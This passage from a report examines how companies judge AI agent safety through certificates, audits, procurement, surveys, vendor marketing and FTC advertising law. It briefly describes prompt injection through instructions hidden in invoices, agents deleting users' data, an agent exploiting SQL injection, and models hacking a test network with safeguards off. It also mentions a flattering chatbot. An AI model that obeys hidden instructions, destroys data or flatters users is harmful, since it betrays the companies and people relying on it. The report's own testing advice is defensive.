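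The most useful figure would be how many applicants fail, or have to fix something serious before they pass. A buyer also needs to know which version of the agent the testers attacked, which tools were connected, and how often their attacks succeeded. Quarterly testing is frequent for a certificate, but the software may change every week. An agent could gain access to a payment system the day after its test and carry the same badge for almost three months.

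The company behind AIUC-1 also works in agent insurance, which could give it a reason to certify carefully. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes loses money if it approves bad agents, whereas TRUSTe lost nothing when a certified site cheated its visitors. This would add some of the liability that worked so well in the credence goods experiments. How much it helps depends on what the policies exclude and how much they pay, and a certified agent may not be insured.

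Outside auditors will soon examine some of the largest developers as well. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026. The agreement carries out voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

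Since all six companies agreed to have an auditor, having one won't distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. They could still differ in which auditors they hire, because a developer that expects bad findings has the most to gain from a lenient firm. An auditor that wants to keep a large client also has a reason to be lenient. The problem would be smaller if somebody other than the developer chose the auditor, or if the auditor could publish its findings without the developer's permission. METR's unpaid investigation at Anthropic is a better model than an ordinary audit contract, though most of the key evidence still stayed private.

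An audit of internal controls could also closely resemble a SOC 2 report. The auditor might confirm that a developer has a safety team, that the team reviews each model before release, and that someone signs the review form. For a customer deciding whether to let an agent delete mail, it would matter more whether the auditor saw the safety test results and whether the team has ever stopped a release because of them.

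## How buyers judge the safety of agents and controls

Besides checking certificates and test scores, a company buying an AI agent typically lists its requirements, sends the vendor a security questionnaire, watches a demonstration, sometimes runs a trial, and signs a contract. A year or more later, it decides whether to renew. At most of these steps, the buyer sees a proxy for safety, such as a written answer or a badge, rather than how the agent behaves.

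### From request to renewal

Why a company buys a product affects how closely it looks at safety. Joseph Hubback, an independent consultant, interviewed more than 100 people in and around the security trade for Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020). Companies alarmed by an attack, on themselves or others, compared products by how much they would reduce the risk. Companies that wanted a new capability looked at functions, budget and ease of delivery, and asked only for a minimum level of security. An accounts department that wants to process invoices faster will probably shop this way.

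Its purchase of an agent might go as follows:

| Step | What the buyer sees | What the buyer learns about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Its own list of needs | Nothing yet, though the list settles what it will check later |
| Questionnaire | The seller's written answers | What the seller is willing to put in writing |
| Certificates | Auditors' reports | Mostly how the seller runs its company |
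| Demonstration | The agent doing tasks the seller chose | How the agent behaves when conditions suit the seller |
| Trial | The agent handling the buyer's own mail | How it behaves in ordinary work, and under attack if the buyer stages one |
| Contract | Promises, testing rights and limits on liability | How much money the seller will stake on its claims |
| Renewal | Logs, false alarms and known incidents | How it behaved in real use, apart from failures nobody noticed |

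A buyer might ask in a questionnaire whether the agent needs approval before it sends email. The seller can truthfully answer yes even if an administrator can turn approval off with one click. It would be better to ask how many hidden instructions the agent obeyed in the seller's latest test, and to request the test report. Demonstrations have a similar weakness because the seller picks the examples. If the agent processes invoices, the buyer can bring an invoice with an instruction hidden in white text on a white background.

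The trial is the buyer's first real chance to watch the agent at work. Serious incidents are so rare that a month without one is weak evidence of safety, so the buyer learns far more by planting harmless instructions in test invoices to see whether the agent follows them. An agent that follows 5% of such instructions has only about a 5% chance of resisting every one in a test of 60 (0.95⁶⁰). As with a vendor's own test, the result depends on which attacks the buyer chooses.

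Buyers can learn about a product from its contract, because a promise costs the seller more if the product is bad. A seller that knows its agent's approval step is unreliable would hesitate to promise a refund of a year's fees if the agent ever sends mail without approval. But buyers learn little from a promise that is easy to get. Hubback's interviewees described insurers backing warranties for security products based on marketing material. They also described insurance policies that heavily capped claims.

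By renewal the buyer has a year of logs, which is better evidence than anything it had at the start. It has also trained its staff and connected the agent to its accounting system, so it may keep a mediocre product to avoid the trouble of replacing it.

### Why so few buyers test

Hubback did the interviews between April and September 2020. About half of the interviewees were chief information security officers (CISOs), who run a company's security and usually choose its security products. The rest included vendors, assessors, regulators and company chairs. Each spoke confidentially for at least half an hour and answered open questions before Hubback suggested any explanation.

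Ninety per cent of the people Hubback interviewed said that security technology was not as effective as it should be. "We buy it, and then we cross our fingers," one CISO said. When Hubback asked how they evaluated effectiveness, nearly all needed a couple of minutes to think, and nobody mentioned a common definition of it.

Few of the CISOs described serious testing. Only around 20% brought up penetration tests unprompted, and only a couple spent significant sums, such as more than $10,000 a test. Over half mentioned advice from peers, and 35% mentioned certificates or standards. One chief technology officer guessed that 80% of organisations don't really investigate whether a tool works, 19% look into it to some extent, and 1% test it fully. Other interviewees broadly agreed, but nobody had counted. If the guess is roughly right, a buyer who asks five peers about a product has about a 5%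 chance of reaching at least one who has tested it fully.

Testing is expensive. A telecommunications CISO whose company did test products in its own laboratory put the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars for each detailed set of tests. For most buyers this would be a poor use of money, even if they care about safety. Take the earlier example of a control that costs $30,000 a year, with a 10% yearly chance of a $1 million incident. Suppose the buyer thinks the control is equally likely to prevent half of the loss, which would make it worth $50,000, or a tenth of it, which would make it worth $10,000. On average it is worth exactly what it costs. A perfect test would let the company buy the control only if it is the better kind, and the gain from this would be

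0.5 × ($50,000 − $30,000) = $10,000 a year

Over a three-year contract, the test is worth at most $30,000 to a company, so it shouldn't pay $200,000 for it. A hundred similar companies could share the test for $2,000 each, but each would prefer to let the others pay. Most of Hubback's interviewees who discussed the problem thought vendors should pay for independent assessments and spread the cost across customers through their prices. This solves the problem of sharing the cost, but it gives the assessor a reason to go easy on the vendors who pay it, as TRUSTe did with its clients.

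Career risk and deadlines also discourage buyers from testing products. Boards mostly ask whether the company complies with a standard and resembles its peers, and several interviewees repeated the saying that nobody gets fired for buying IBM. A CISO who chooses a well-known product can defend the choice if it fails, whereas spending six months testing an obscure one delays the project and the CISO may still be wrong about it. Secure government agencies, which put protection first and face less commercial pressure to hurry, do inspect designs in depth.

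The 90% figure describes interviewees, some of whom sell assessments or competing products, but eSecurity Planet's *Most Security Product Buyers Aren't Getting Promised Results* applied it to "security buyers". Garrison Technology, a security vendor, paid for Hubback's time, although Hubback kept editorial control. Debate Security urged private companies to move towards the standards of the most secure government agencies, and named Garrison among the vendors that already serve both. The findings about testing are more convincing than the 90% figure because the CISOs were admitting something unflattering about their own work. However, a CISO who tests products but didn't think to mention it would have looked like one who doesn't.

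### What buyers say they will do

Surveys of people who buy AI agents mostly measure what economists call stated preferences (what people say they would choose) rather than revealed preferences (what they choose when they have to give something up). A manager can sincerely tell a pollster that safety is essential and then sign with the cheaper seller.

Okta announced that 98% of the 150 decision-makers in its January 2026 survey would take agent controls into account when renewing software. That total includes 17% who called the controls a "significant requirement", 59% who said they would have a strong positive influence, and 22% who said they would have a moderate one. The 17%, or about 26 people, seem most likely to drop a product that lacks controls. The other respondents' answers are consistent with renewing it anyway.

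Okta also asked about Cross App Access, a protocol it promotes that lets a company approve, limit and revoke an agent's access to other software. Ninety-five per cent of respondents said it would improve their confidence in deploying AI. This is unsurprising, since the published description lists benefits and no costs. Their confidence also doesn't show that the agents would be safe. The protocol could keep the accounts agent out of the payroll system, but it wouldn't prevent prompt injection through the mailbox.

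Okta also applies answers about agent controls in general to one specific product. It first reports that 17% of respondents consider such controls a requirement and 59% consider them a strong influence. It then adds these figures together and reports that 76% see Cross App Access itself as a critical or strong influence on purchases. Okta was addressing software makers, whom it wants to adopt the protocol, and the second claim gives them a stronger reason to do so. Only 27% of respondents agreed that their present identity systems were fully equipped to govern agents at scale. That result deserves more attention, and it is less flattering to companies like Okta, which presumably supply many of those systems.

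VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* reports on a survey of 107 companies in June 2026. Only 82 gave their agent security tools an overall rating, which averaged 4.2 out of 5, and 59% of respondents planned a change within a year. VentureBeat concluded that companies were satisfied with controls they were preparing to replace. However, the question about changes covered any "new, additional, or replacement" product, so it would also count a company that liked its filter and wanted to add a logging tool.

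High satisfaction is weak evidence that a control works. A filter that never interrupts anyone is pleasant to use even if it detects nothing. Companies with more than 1,000 employees were less satisfied than smaller ones (3.97 against 4.36) and more likely to report an incident or near miss (63% against 49%). Those experiences may have made them more critical, although large companies may simply be harder to please.

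For 82% of the companies, the main layer of agent security came from an AI developer or a cloud provider, such as OpenAI or Microsoft, while each specialist vendor had a share in the low single digits. These figures are closer to a revealed preference because they describe what companies already use, but buyers didn't necessarily compare the options and prefer the big providers. Many of these controls come with a model or cloud service the company already has, so some buyers may never have made a separate choice.

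Incidents seem to speed up buying. Of companies that had suffered an incident or near miss, 42% planned to buy within 90 days, compared with 14% of those that had not. Among companies with a confirmed incident, the share was 53%, probably 10 of 19 companies.

VentureBeat thought buyers were overlooking identity products, which give each agent its own login. Only about one in ten companies whose agents shared logins and that had already had an incident was considering such a product. The evidence that this is a mistake is weak. Of the 74 companies with shared logins, 47 had had an incident or near miss, compared with 9 of the 22 without them, but the margin of error on that 23-percentage-point gap is about as large as the gap itself.

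### Labels on speakers and light bulbs

Researchers have studied stated and revealed preferences more carefully for internet-connected consumer devices. Many of their experiments use a label modelled on the nutrition panel on food. *Ask the Experts* (2020) describes how researchers developed the label by questioning 22 privacy and security experts over three rounds and then interviewing 15 consumers.

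Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, in *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers’ Risk Perception* (2021), tested the label's contents on 1,371 Americans. Participants imagined buying a smart speaker or light bulb that fit their budget and had the features they wanted. They then saw a label with a single fact on it, such as whether the device received security updates, and said how it changed their view of the risk and their willingness to buy. Each participant did this for three facts.

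Most of the labels worked as the researchers intended, but they changed perceived risk more than willingness to buy. One label was for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The odds that participants saw less risk were 46 times as high with this label as with a baseline label, which stated only that the device used data to do its job. The odds that they became more willing to buy were 8 times as high. Some people evidently believed the device was safer but didn't want the inconvenience of the extra step.

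People became more worried when they saw a label with a promised average repair time of one month, because most wanted flaws fixed within days. The researchers had expected the label to reassure them, since industry guidelines suggest fixing the most severe flaws within a month. Microsoft needed about five months to fix EchoLeak in Copilot, and a buyer who doesn't know how long repairs normally take might judge a vendor that publishes such a figure more harshly than one that publishes nothing.

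Participants were less confident about the meaning of "security audit" than about most other terms. Of the reassuring security labels, the one reporting internal and external audits raised willingness to buy the least. Emami-Naeini and colleagues expected their results to exaggerate the effects of labels, because shoppers in a real store have many other things to look at.

In their next experiment, reported in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues asked 180 people to choose between discount coupons for a $60 device that the participants believed was about to go on sale. Each row of one list offered a $35 coupon for a version without security updates or a coupon for a version with automatic updates. The second coupon started at $35 and fell by $5 a row to $10. Someone who still chose the updates at $15, but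 not at $10, valued them at between $20 and $25. The researchers said they would honour one randomly chosen row, which gave participants a financial reason to answer truthfully. The device didn't exist, and everyone received $10 and an explanation afterwards.

In the second part, 50 of these people compared three speakers that differed only in their labels. They would pay about $38 more for the speaker with the best label than for the one with the worst, and about $34 more for it than for one whose label said "not disclosed" throughout. They would also pay about $23 more for the undisclosed speaker than for the one with the worst label. The last two amounts should add up to the first, but they total $57. The list stopped at $45, which may be part of the reason, so the order of the preferences is more reliable than the dollar figures.

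The $23 figure weakens the case for voluntary disclosure. According to the unravelling argument, buyers assume the worst about a seller that discloses nothing, so nearly every seller discloses. But 15 of the 50 participants in this study said they assumed an unlabelled speaker was much like others on the market. A manufacturer with poor security therefore does better by disclosing nothing, and Emami-Naeini and colleagues recommended making labels compulsory.

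Sales data partly support the idea that buyers reward security. *IoT Market Dynamics* (Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2024) combined a Dutch consumer association's expert ratings with almost four years of sales from a large online shop. A device rated about 1.5 points higher for security and privacy, on a scale of 1 to 10, sold 56% more, after allowing for price and other factors. The link weakened as prices rose. Devices sold 69% more when the shop gave full information on how long they would receive updates.

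These are revealed preferences, but they may not be preferences for security. A well-known brand may both secure its products better and sell more of them, and Vetrivel and colleagues don't claim that security caused the extra sales. They also found no correlation between experts' security ratings and ordinary customers' scores. Customers can tell whether a camera has a sharp picture, but not whether a stranger could get into it. When security chiefs rely on their peers' opinions of a product, those peers may also be unable to judge how secure it is.

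### How far this carries over to agents

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how safety information affects people choosing an AI agent, though one may exist. The closest recent work concerns other kinds of AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flatters its users, with 2,610 participants. The stronger warnings reduced moral trust in the chatbot by less than a fifth of a standard deviation and had little effect on how much people followed its advice. If agent warnings work similarly, they could slightly lower customers' opinion of an agent without changing the permissions they give it.

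Evidence on whether trust labels reassure people is mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which labels made people trust an AI system more and another in which they didn't. One possible explanation is that a label helps most when a system seems moderately trustworthy, because people have already made up their minds about systems that seem clearly trustworthy or untrustworthy. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), on software that gives automated investment advice, adds that people may not recognise or understand a label. For example, the AIUC-1 label can't do much to reassure a buyer who has never heard of it.

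The device experiments probably apply best to agents when the safer option is less convenient. A company may agree that approving every outgoing message is safer and still choose the agent that doesn't ask for approval, just as participants wouldn't pay extra for multi-factor authentication over a password. Developers left more than half of the safety entries in the AI Agent Index empty. Buyers may treat a missing safety result as average, which would help explain why developers lose so little by not reporting one.

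The dollar figures shouldn't carry over at all to companies buying agents. A shopper spends $60 of their own money on a speaker that will behave much the same in every home, while a professional buyer spends an employer's budget on an agent whose safety depends on which tools and permissions it gets. Several departments may also have a say in the purchase. Professional buyers can ask follow-up questions, which shoppers can't, but Hubback's interviews suggest that many of them don't.

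Researchers could test how buyers judge agents' safety by giving purchasing managers a fixed budget and a choice between two similar agents. They would randomly vary whether the managers see a certificate, the share of planted attacks that succeeded, or no safety information. If the certificate changed as many decisions as the attack results did, sellers would have little reason to publish the attack results.

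### Who writes the questions

Buyers who lack the time to test products often use someone else's checklist. *AI security beyond the model*, a 2026 buyers' guide from NSS Labs, carries the name of the testing firm that closed in 2020. Bob Walder and Ian Foo of NSS Labs wrote it with five contributors from F5, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. F5 sells security products and published the guide on its own website, alongside invitations to meet its executives and discuss AI security.

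Much of the advice is good. Walder and Foo tell buyers to ask for false-alarm rates as well as detection rates, and to have the vendor demonstrate the product on the buyer's own systems. They ask what happens when a control fails, since a filter that times out may let everything through without alerting anyone. Like David C, they prefer limits that make an action technically impossible. Some of these demands are inconvenient for large vendors, including the contributors' employers. For example, the guide advises customers to negotiate the right to attack the product themselves and to treat a vendor's refusal as a warning sign.

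Walder and Foo's choice of subject still favours the sellers. They concentrate on runtime guardrails, already one of the most crowded parts of the market, and their questions mostly help a company decide which guardrail to buy, not whether it needs one. None of their seven areas covers restoring deleted data, which was the urgent problem for the users of Replit and PocketOS. They also expect products to connect with a customer's existing identity and monitoring systems, which is useful to customers but probably easier for an established supplier than for a startup.

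The guide calls for measurable standards but gives no numbers. Detection accuracy should "remain high" under stress, delays should stay within "acceptable thresholds", and alerts should be prompt. The omission is understandable, because a bank and a bakery need different numbers, but it means nearly every vendor can claim to comply. Walder and Foo also advise buyers to insist on results from recognised independent testing organisations, presumably including NSS Labs.

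A buyer can make the list more useful by writing down a pass mark before meeting any seller. For the accounts agent, the buyer might require that none of 60 planted invoices causes the agent to send correspondence outside the company, and that no more than one harmless message in 1,000 sets off an alarm. The buyer should also take away the agent's permission to send attachments and run the same test without any new control. If the agent then passes and the accounts department can still do its work, the company may not need to buy anything.

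## How vendor content changes judgements of risk

A buyer who sets a pass mark for an agent already has some idea of how dangerous agents are. Most buyers have little experience of serious agent incidents, so that idea comes largely from what they have read and watched, and control vendors produce a lot of this material. Research on memory, health campaigns and advertising shows fairly well how such material affects people, although hardly any of that research concerns AI agents.

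### Vivid cases and frightening messages

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Availability* (1973) by playing lists of names to people. Each list named 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who judged whether a list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

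Judging how common an event is by how easily it comes to mind usually works, because common events are easier to recall. It fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. The Replit deletion has a named victim, a date and an agent that claimed to have "panicked", while a project in which the agent deleted nothing leaves no story to remember. Repetition probably adds to the effect, since a buyer may read about the same incident on five vendors' websites.

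Fear can also move people to act, and a message that describes a danger for this purpose is called a fear appeal. According to one widely used theory, summarised in *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, people who believe they can do something effective about a danger tend to deal with it, while others tend to deal with their fear instead, for example by dismissing the message. A vendor's web page that describes stolen correspondence and then offers a free trial presents both a threat and a remedy. Under this theory, it can persuade readers who believe the remedy works, even if it doesn't.

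*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 127 articles on fear appeals, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. People who saw a fear appeal scored on average 0.29 standard deviations higher than comparison groups on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This effect is modest. If scores are normally distributed, a random person who saw the message would score higher than a random person who didn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The effect was larger when the message stated that the recommended action works, and when it described the danger as severe and likely.

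Fear appeals also worked better for actions that people take once than for those they have to repeat. They may therefore be better at getting people to buy controls, such as a filter for the accounts agent, than at getting people to use them properly, which involves repeated tasks such as reading the agent's logs every week.

Researchers disagree about how much fear changes what people do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear influenced attitudes more than intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening flipchart did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes another study in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. That result may be an exception, because Tannenbaum and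 colleagues found no general conditions under which fear appeals backfire.

The evidence from computer security is less settled. *Cyber Security Fear Appeals* (Renaud and Dupuis, 2019) found that experiments varied so much in design and results that it was hard to draw practical advice from them, and proposed a standard procedure for future ones. *As Advertised?* (Akgul, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 experiment in which fear changed people's behaviour, and a replication in which fear worked especially well when the message used fears the audience already shared.

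In *When information security depends on font size*, people who saw a prominent, highly threatening warning were more afraid and more willing to protect themselves than those who saw a milder, less prominent one. But the groups didn't differ significantly in how vulnerable they thought they were. A vendor's warning could therefore make buyers more willing to buy a control without changing their estimate of the risk. Comparing their estimates before and after they read the warning wouldn't reveal this effect.

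### What viewers learned from VPN advertisements

The best-studied security advertising is probably for virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN sends a person's internet traffic through an encrypted connection to the VPN company's computers. This hides the traffic from the local network and the internet provider, but doesn't stop anyone from typing a password into a fake website. VPN companies pay YouTube creators to promote the service in their videos.

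*Investigating Influencer VPN Ads on YouTube*, by Akgul, Roberts and colleagues, estimates how common these advertisements are from a random sample of about 86 million videos, or 1.4% of YouTube. The researchers searched the English subtitles of the more popular videos and chose 243 with VPN advertisements to analyse in detail. These had 63 million views, which suggests about 4.4 billion views across YouTube. The real number is probably higher, because the search missed videos without English subtitles.

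For each claim in an advertisement, the researchers recorded who the attacker was, what the attacker did, what was at risk and how the VPN helped. Many claims were vague about one or more of these. The researchers also found overpromises and exaggerations, such as one creator telling viewers that they "won't ever have to worry about anything on the internet again". The advertisements differed a lot by company. VirtualShield, which sponsored only right-wing or conspiratorial videos, had the highest proportion of exaggerated advertisements, while many of Surfshark's focused on access to films and other media.

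In their later study, Akgul and colleagues looked at whether viewers believed these claims. They collected YouTube viewing histories from 217 Americans, used software to find the VPN advertisements each person had been exposed to, and asked participants about their beliefs. People with more exposure were more familiar with VPN brands and believed more strongly in exaggerated internet threats. But they found no significant link between exposure and beliefs, accurate or misleading, about what VPNs can do.

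The advertisements may have made viewers more fearful, or companies may have advertised on channels whose viewers were already fearful. Akgul and colleagues consider both explanations plausible, and viewing histories can't distinguish between them. The lack of a detected correlation with beliefs about VPNs is weak evidence that the advertisements taught viewers nothing, because in a simple comparison of 217 people, a real but weak correlation of 0.1 would go undetected more than two-thirds of the time.

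If the advertisements did cause the fear, they mainly affected p in the earlier calculation of what a control is worth, p × L × r > c. Viewers came to expect more attacks without learning more about r, the share of the loss that the product prevents. A buyer who learns about agents from vendors' websites may likewise become convinced of the danger but be no better at telling a good filter from a bad one.

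### Patients who asked for Paxil

American drug companies advertise prescription medicines directly to the public, and people have long argued about whether this causes overtreatment or prevents undertreatment. In *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, Kravitz and colleagues (2005) tested part of this question by sending actors on 298 unannounced visits to 152 doctors in California and New York. Each doctor was due to see two actors. One portrayed major depression, for which an antidepressant is a standard treatment. The other portrayed an adjustment disorder, a usually temporary low mood brought on by circumstances, for which the benefit of a drug is doubtful.

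In about a third of the visits, the actor asked for Paxil, an advertised antidepressant, by name. In another third, the actor asked for medication in general, and in the rest, the actor made no request. The table gives the share of visits in which the doctor prescribed an antidepressant.

| What the actor asked for | Major depression | Adjustment disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 10% |
| Medication in general | 76% | 39% |
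| Paxil by name | 53% | 55% |

Requests helped some patients who needed treatment. Kravitz and colleagues counted an antidepressant, a referral to a mental health specialist or a follow-up within two weeks as minimally acceptable care for major depression. Among actors playing patients with major depression, 56% of those who asked for nothing received such care, compared with 90% of those who asked for Paxil and 98% of those who asked for medication in general.

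The brand name seems to have weakened the doctors' judgement. Doctors prescribed three times as often for major depression as for adjustment disorder when an actor asked for nothing, and about twice as often when an actor asked for medication in general. When an actor asked for Paxil, they prescribed equally often for both conditions. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer guide to medicines, reports that two-thirds of the actors portraying adjustment disorder who got a drug after asking for Paxil were prescribed Paxil, while none of those who asked for nothing were.

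A security chief could be in a similar position to these doctors if a finance director read an alarming article about agents and asked for either better protection or a particular vendor's product. The trial suggests that either request would lead to more purchases, but that the security chief would think less about whether the company needs a product if the director had asked for it by name.

Whether such requests do more good than harm depends on how many companies need the product. Suppose security chiefs respond as the doctors did, and 20 of 100 companies need a certain control. If every finance director asks for it by name, about 4 more of the 20 that need it will buy it, but so will about 36 more of the 80 that don't. In the earlier example with the accounts agent, a needless purchase and a missed one each cost a company $20,000 a year on average, so the requests would do far more harm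 than good. They would do more good than harm only if over two-thirds of companies needed the control. If the finance directors made general requests instead, the threshold would be about 39%.

These figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because doctors and security chiefs make decisions under different conditions. Doctors have agreed criteria for diagnosing depression and drugs that have been through clinical trials, while security chiefs have no agreed criteria for judging the risk from an agent and often no good test of the control. A doctor can also refuse a patient more easily than a security chief can refuse a finance director, so requests might have an even larger effect in companies. But a company can take months over a purchase and consult several people, while a doctor decides within one appointment.

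The trial tested requests rather than advertisements, so it doesn't show how many people ask for a drug after seeing it advertised, or whether the advertisement made them more worried. The actors were all middle-aged white women, according to HealthDay's *Consumer Ads Can Alter Prescribing Patterns*, so doctors might have responded differently to other patients.

### The victims vendors seldom write about

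Vendor content can also give buyers a false picture of who gets attacked, even if every report is accurate. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) examined 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security companies and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the companies' reports (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, which includes charities, activists and journalists, and 22 (about 4%) made such attacks their main subject.

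Maschmeyer and colleagues argue that security companies publish these reports mainly to attract customers, and so prefer to cover attacks with a new method, a prominent victim and a famous attacker. For example, one group of hackers spent an estimated $1,000 on stealing passwords, mostly from Tibetan activists. No security company had reported on the campaign before Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described it. Six months later, a company wrote about the same hackers, who were using more sophisticated methods by then.

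The 13% figure alone doesn't prove neglect, because nobody knows what share of all targeted attacks hit civil society. The record on APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, is better evidence. Civil society made up 21% of the group's targets in one campaign and 36% in another, but of 57 company reports on APT28, 15 mentioned civil society and only two gave it priority.

Security companies may see fewer of these attacks because activists can rarely afford their products. That probably explains part of the gap, but not all of it. For example, in a report on another group, Trend Micro described the targets as government, healthcare, transport and high-tech industries. The report's technical appendix listed a web address that imitated a Tibetan news site, but the report didn't discuss the address. Independent researchers are also biased, because they choose to study civil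 society. Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge this and use the independent reports only to show that the companies left out real attacks.

The same incentives apply to research on agents. A leak from the accounts mailbox would also harm the suppliers and customers who had written to it. They don't buy controls for the agent, so a vendor gains little by investigating how a leak affects them.

### Familiar attacks at a higher speed

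Vendors also tend to emphasise what is new when they write about criminals who use AI. Darktrace's *Security After Signatures* (2026) describes AI as reshaping the threat and argues that "behavioral detection", which Darktrace sells, is becoming essential. The company's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* says that protection against AI requires capabilities many organisations haven't built. It also reports that 33% of the malicious emails Darktrace observed in 2025 had more than 1,000 characters, and treats this as a sign that a language model probably wrote them. But people wrote long fraudulent emails well before language models existed, so length alone is poor evidence. A TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the software company GitLab goes further in its title, *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*.

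Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described the same trend on 24 November 2026 but concluded that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) says that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers combined agent software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found the agents searched quickly and exhaustively and cost little to run. Even so, good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

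The NCSC's account supports vendors' warnings that the danger is increasing. It gives much less support to the idea that companies need a new kind of product, because they can often deal with a faster version of an old attack by patching their software sooner. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easier to detect, although the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier. Chismon has separately warned that autonomous AI defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on, which is a direct objection to the advice in TechRadar's title.

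Vendors' own cases sometimes support the NCSC. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Eric Loui of CrowdStrike on an attack against a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker gave an AI agent very basic instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a SQL injection weakness, a kind of flaw developers have long known how to prevent. The speed and lack of human guidance make this alarming story memorable.

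The NCSC doesn't sell filters, but its evidence also has limits. Neither Martin nor Johnson gives a number for the "marked rise", and the claim rests at least partly on incidents that organisations reported. Three weeks earlier, Martin had written in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts hadn't yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. The two accounts may use different measures, or the evidence may have changed as more reports came in.

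The finding that attacks aren't novel could also go out of date quickly. On 1 December the NCSC warned of a major step up in AI's hacking ability, after the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated company network. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the institute hadn't planted any weakness for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Two models succeeded in total, and the institute saw both form hypotheses and build their own tools, which it had not seen in earlier tests.

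The simulated network had no security staff to respond, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access than the institute intended. The NCSC therefore said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It still expects openly available models to reach a similar level during 2027. Its main advice was to take systems off the internet where possible and patch the rest within hours. It didn't recommend an entirely new kind of defence, even though the result was a real advance in what attackers can do.

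### The cost of ignoring vendors

Forrester argues that security teams that dismiss vendors' reports as hype become complacent and miss useful information. It says these teams pay too much attention to novel attacks, while the reports show attackers using AI to speed up familiar methods such as phishing. A careful reader could have learned this from the reports before the NCSC observed it.

Forrester sells advice on how to respond to such reports, so it benefits when people keep reading them. Its argument is still sound, because checking a warning costs much less than buying a product. Suppose a company reads ten vendor warnings and only one applies to its systems. If each check costs $1,000 and finding the real problem saves $30,000, the company gains $20,000 by checking all ten. Buying a $30,000 product after each warning would cost $300,000.

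Security chiefs can also choose how they pass the warnings on. According to TechInformed, Leigh McMullen of Gartner told a conference audience that fear "might secure a quick budget increase" but rarely serves an organisation's long-term aims. McMullen's colleague Christine Lee suggested showing the board a measure of current protection and the price of raising it. For example, if only 20% of critical systems have a procedure for recovering from ransomware, the board could see what it would cost to reach 70% or 80%.

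The Institute of Cancer Research in London tried this approach with 11 measures, and its executives agreed on the levels they wanted in a single meeting. Its security budget has since grown by 37%. The method may not have caused the increase, and Gartner has a reason to publicise a success. But the executives could choose between stated levels of protection at stated prices, which they couldn't do from a story about a rogue agent.

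## What the law requires of these claims

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. The law applies to advertising for AI agents as it does to advertising for other products. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, treats it as settled that AI products have no exemption. The FTC has used this law several times against exaggerated claims about what an AI product can do, but very rarely against exaggerated claims about the danger the product protects against.

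### Deception and substantiation

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect a choice such as whether to buy. Leaving something out can also be deceptive. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to mislead.

Suppose a vendor advertises that its filter "stops prompt injection" and the filter stops 70% of attacks. A reasonable buyer could take the claim to mean that almost no attacks get through. The difference is material to a company deciding whether a clerk still needs to approve the emails its accounts agent sends.

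When an advertisement targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. It may therefore expect a head of security to see through a slogan that would mislead someone without security expertise. Some slogans, probably including "helps you take control of agent sprawl", are too vague to be true or false.

A seller must also have evidence for an objective claim before making it, a requirement called substantiation. A vendor that advertises "blocks 99% of attacks" without having tested its filter can break the law even if a later test confirms the figure. Benesch's *One Year In, FTC's "Operation AI Comply" Continues Under New Administration* (2025) describes a company that sold "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing it against human lawyers.

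The amount of evidence the seller needs depends partly on the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting better evidence and what experts in the field would consider adequate. If the advertisement mentions a test, the seller must have at least the kind of evidence the advertisement implies.

Sellers don't have to publish this evidence. They can keep it private until the FTC asks for it, so a buyer comparing two filters still can't tell which vendor's figure is based on a proper test. The rule helps buyers only if vendors think the FTC might ask to see the evidence.

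### Four questions that left the FTC's website

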